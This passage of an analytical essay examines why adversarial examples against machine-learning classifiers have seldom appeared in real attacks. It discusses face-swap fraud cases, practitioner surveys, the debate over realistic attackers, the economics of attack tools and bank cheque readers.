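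Later cases used face-swapping software and followed much the same pattern. *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), an entry in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people. He got past a financial platform's face check, entered 23 accounts and stole 15,996 yuan. A court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. The entry does not give the number of accounts he tried, but the theft turned out not to be worth the punishment. The incentive condition can still hold in such cases, because it depends on what attackers expect to gain, even if they are wrong.

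OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) reports that police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 moving face videos. Fraudsters used the videos to pass face checks, register false accounts and run scams. The entry gives no figure for the losses. The monitor marks its summaries of both cases as AI-generated, so their numbers call for more caution than those in a court record.

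Neither summary identifies the component that failed. If the software put the victim's face on a moving head, the matcher may again have identified the face correctly, and the check for a live person, which may itself be learned, may have failed. Machine learning clearly helped the attackers, because face-swapping software is itself learned and lets a fraudster produce a moving likeness without skill in animation. So progress in machine learning can make a face check easier to attack even if the weakness has nothing to do with how the matcher was built.

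### What practitioners worry about

The people who build and protect these systems have mostly treated adversarial examples as a low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several surveys. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues asked 28 companies about attacks on machine learning. Most did not know how to respond to such attacks, and the companies worried most about poisoning. In 2021 Boenisch and colleagues reported that many developers had never thought about securing their models. In 2022 Bieringer and colleagues concluded that most of the developers they interviewed did not understand the subject well enough to secure a working system, though a third said they felt insecure about it.

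Kathrin Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners for their opinions on defences against attacks on machine learning, and the general response was "Why do so?"

Sun and colleagues examined phone apps that contain machine learning models and found that 41 per cent did nothing to protect the models. An attacker can often copy an unprotected model and calculate its gradients, so secrecy does not explain why attackers did not use gradients against those apps.

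Opinion surveys don't measure how often attacks happen. A developer who has never looked for adversarial examples will not have found any, and may rank them low out of ignorance. But some specialists give an economic reason for ranking them low. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that many more common attacks already got past detectors, and asked "why prioritize this one?" He added that calculating an adversarial example takes a criminal little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them.

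Little evidence supports predictions of a wave of such attacks. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30 per cent of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The database does not cover cyberattacks in general, and victims do not report every attack, so the search cannot show how wrong Gartner's prediction was.

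### The dispute over realistic attackers

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues had already objected that research on invisible changes did not match any real security problem. The group included Goodfellow, who had helped start that research. They looked for a product or service whose attacker would need a change that nobody could see, but found no convincing example.

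Different attackers have to preserve different things. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers want the stream to get past detection. A spammer can create an entirely new picture as long as it delivers the advertisement. Someone banned from a building can wear any disguise that doesn't make the guards suspicious. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone in private may not need to hide the attack from anyone.

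Gilmer and colleagues also compared well-known laboratory attacks with easier ones. Instead of putting stickers on a stop sign, an attacker could knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. An impostor might fool a face recogniser with printed spectacles, but a good prosthetic disguise might fool both the recogniser and a guard.

These examples also apply to hand-crafted components. Gilmer and colleagues state that adversarial examples, unlike poisoned training data, are not specific to learned functions. They study learned functions because important products use them and their failures can surprise even someone who has measured their error on test data.

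Later work supports parts of the objection. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says it is unclear how the usual threat model applies to deployed vision systems, and notes that attackers have other methods. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had described as real, many of them from the public list MITRE Atlas. In some cases, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. In others, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, though this concerns network traffic, not images.

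One reply comes from Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which compares attacking a model with breaking into the computer that runs it. Submitting an altered input is a normal use of the system, which is much safer than hacking it and may be easier to do on a large scale. This lowers the risk part of C. But the same applies to submitting a blurred logo, so it gives attackers a reason to prefer altered inputs to hacking, and no particular reason to calculate a gradient.

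A better argument for subtle changes is that they may work for longer before anyone detects them. Gilmer and colleagues accept this, and also that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny. Suppose a visible attack earns 100 dollars a day for two days before the defender blocks it, and a subtle one earns the same for 30 days. The subtle attack would then be more profitable as long as it cost less than 2,800 dollars more than the visible one.

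Tools can also spread the cost. If building a tool costs F, each use costs c, and attackers use it n times, the average cost per use is

C = F/n + c

A tool that costs 10,000 dollars to build adds only 20 cents to the cost of each use if it is used 50,000 times. The network in Qingdao shows that criminals can produce false face videos on that scale. They could do the same with adversarial examples if someone built a reliable tool, and researchers have already published much of the necessary code. Papernot and Goodfellow, for instance, released CleverHans, an open-source library intended for testing models.

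The objection is therefore strongest when applied to what criminals have done so far. Simple distortions still got past commercial filters in 2018 and 2022, so attackers had little reason to use anything better. If defenders build filters that can handle blurring and noise, the easiest remaining method may be a computed perturbation.

Documents may be an exception to the claim that no attacker needs an invisible change. When a person approves a payment by reading a page and a machine carries it out by reading the same page, an attacker might want the person and the machine to read different amounts. Banks have used learned readers on such documents since 1996.

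### The test posed by cheque readers

Handling money does not seem to be enough to attract attackers to a learned component. NCR's cheque reader was in use long before researchers described adversarial examples, yet there is no well-documented case of someone preparing a cheque to fool the network that read the amount.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody tried. Banks have little reason to publicise fraud, and a deliberate misreading would be hard to tell from the many accidental ones. LeCun and colleagues measured how often the system made mistakes, but not whether customers had caused any of them on purpose.

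Still, the attack looks unattractive on each term of the condition. The gain is hard to keep, because a misread amount mostly moves money between the cheque's writer and its recipient. If the machine reads 100 dollars as 900, the recipient gains 800 dollars at the writer's expense, but the writer will see the wrong sum on a bank statement, and the cheque gives the right amount in words as well as figures. If the two are working together, they gain nothing overall unless the bank ends up covering the difference, for example because the writer's account is empty. But then they could write a cheque for 900 dollars without fooling the machine.

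An attack on a cheque reader is also less likely to succeed than image spam was. A spammer succeeds whenever OCR fails to read the forbidden word, so almost any heavy distortion will do, but a cheque fraudster needs the system to read a particular wrong amount with high confidence. If the amount were crudely distorted, the system would probably reject the cheque and pass it to a person.

Practising an attack on a cheque reader would have been slow and risky. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if its ordinary users may not learn what it decided, or learn only after a delay. A bank customer had to submit a real cheque for every query and wait for the result. Lowd and Meek's attacks on spam filters took thousands of queries, and the account number on each cheque could have been traced to a customer. Calculating the change on a substitute network would have avoided the queries,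 but in 1996 nobody had yet shown that such changes transfer between neural networks. Altering a cheque by hand so that both the clerk and the machine read a larger sum required neither queries nor a substitute network.

An online face check removes several of these obstacles. The fraudster can use a victim's name, work remotely and learn the result almost at once. A successful attempt may let the fraudster open an account or sell invoices, and the victim may not know about it. These differences may explain why fraudsters attacked face checks but left few signs of having attacked cheque readers, although both controlled access to money.

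The cheque case thus counts against the simple claim that attackers come as soon as a learned component guards something valuable. It does not refute the fuller condition, but that condition can become too flexible, because whenever an attack fails to appear, someone can find a deterrent that explains why. To be informative, the account has to predict something before the evidence arrives. Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 argument implied that attackers would keep using easy, visible changes, and the phishing pages of July 2022 fit that prediction. The account also predicts attacks on any service that lets anonymous people upload documents, see the result at once and withdraw money.

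### Why the causes are hard to separate

An increase in attacks after 2016 would fit the incentive account, the accuracy account, or an explanation based on public tools, because several things changed at about the same time. Face search became much more accurate between 2013 and 2018. By the time the tax fraudsters began in 2018, a government system was relying on face checks. Research on adversarial examples grew rapidly after 2013, CleverHans had appeared by 2016, and Yahoo published its pornography detector in 2017.

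The number of known attacks also depends on how hard people look for them. It is roughly the number of systems in use, multiplied by the average number of attacks on each and by the share of attacks that someone discovers and reports. If all three double, known attacks increase eightfold, although the average system faces only twice as many. Nobody had counted the 4,353 disguised advertisements before Yuan and colleagues built Malèna. Their discovery shows that such advertising existed in 2018, but not when it began.

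The number of research papers is a poor guide to when attacks for gain began, because researchers and criminals have different interests. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 63 per cent ran their tests on images, while 5 per cent considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, where paid attackers were already active. Only 20 per cent experimented on real systems. The focus on images fits Papernot and Goodfellow's explanation, since images were where deep learning had most visibly begun to work.

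Separating the causes requires comparing cases that differ in only one of them. The four detectors in Yuan and colleagues' study come close to such a comparison for public access. Anyone could download Yahoo's network and test pictures on it without limit, whereas the other three were closed services. If access to the model had mattered most to the spammers, Yahoo's network should have missed the most pictures, but it caught 39.7 per cent, more than any of the others. The comparison is imperfect, because the spammers were probably trying to get past the filters of the sites where they posted, and the detectors may have differed in quality.
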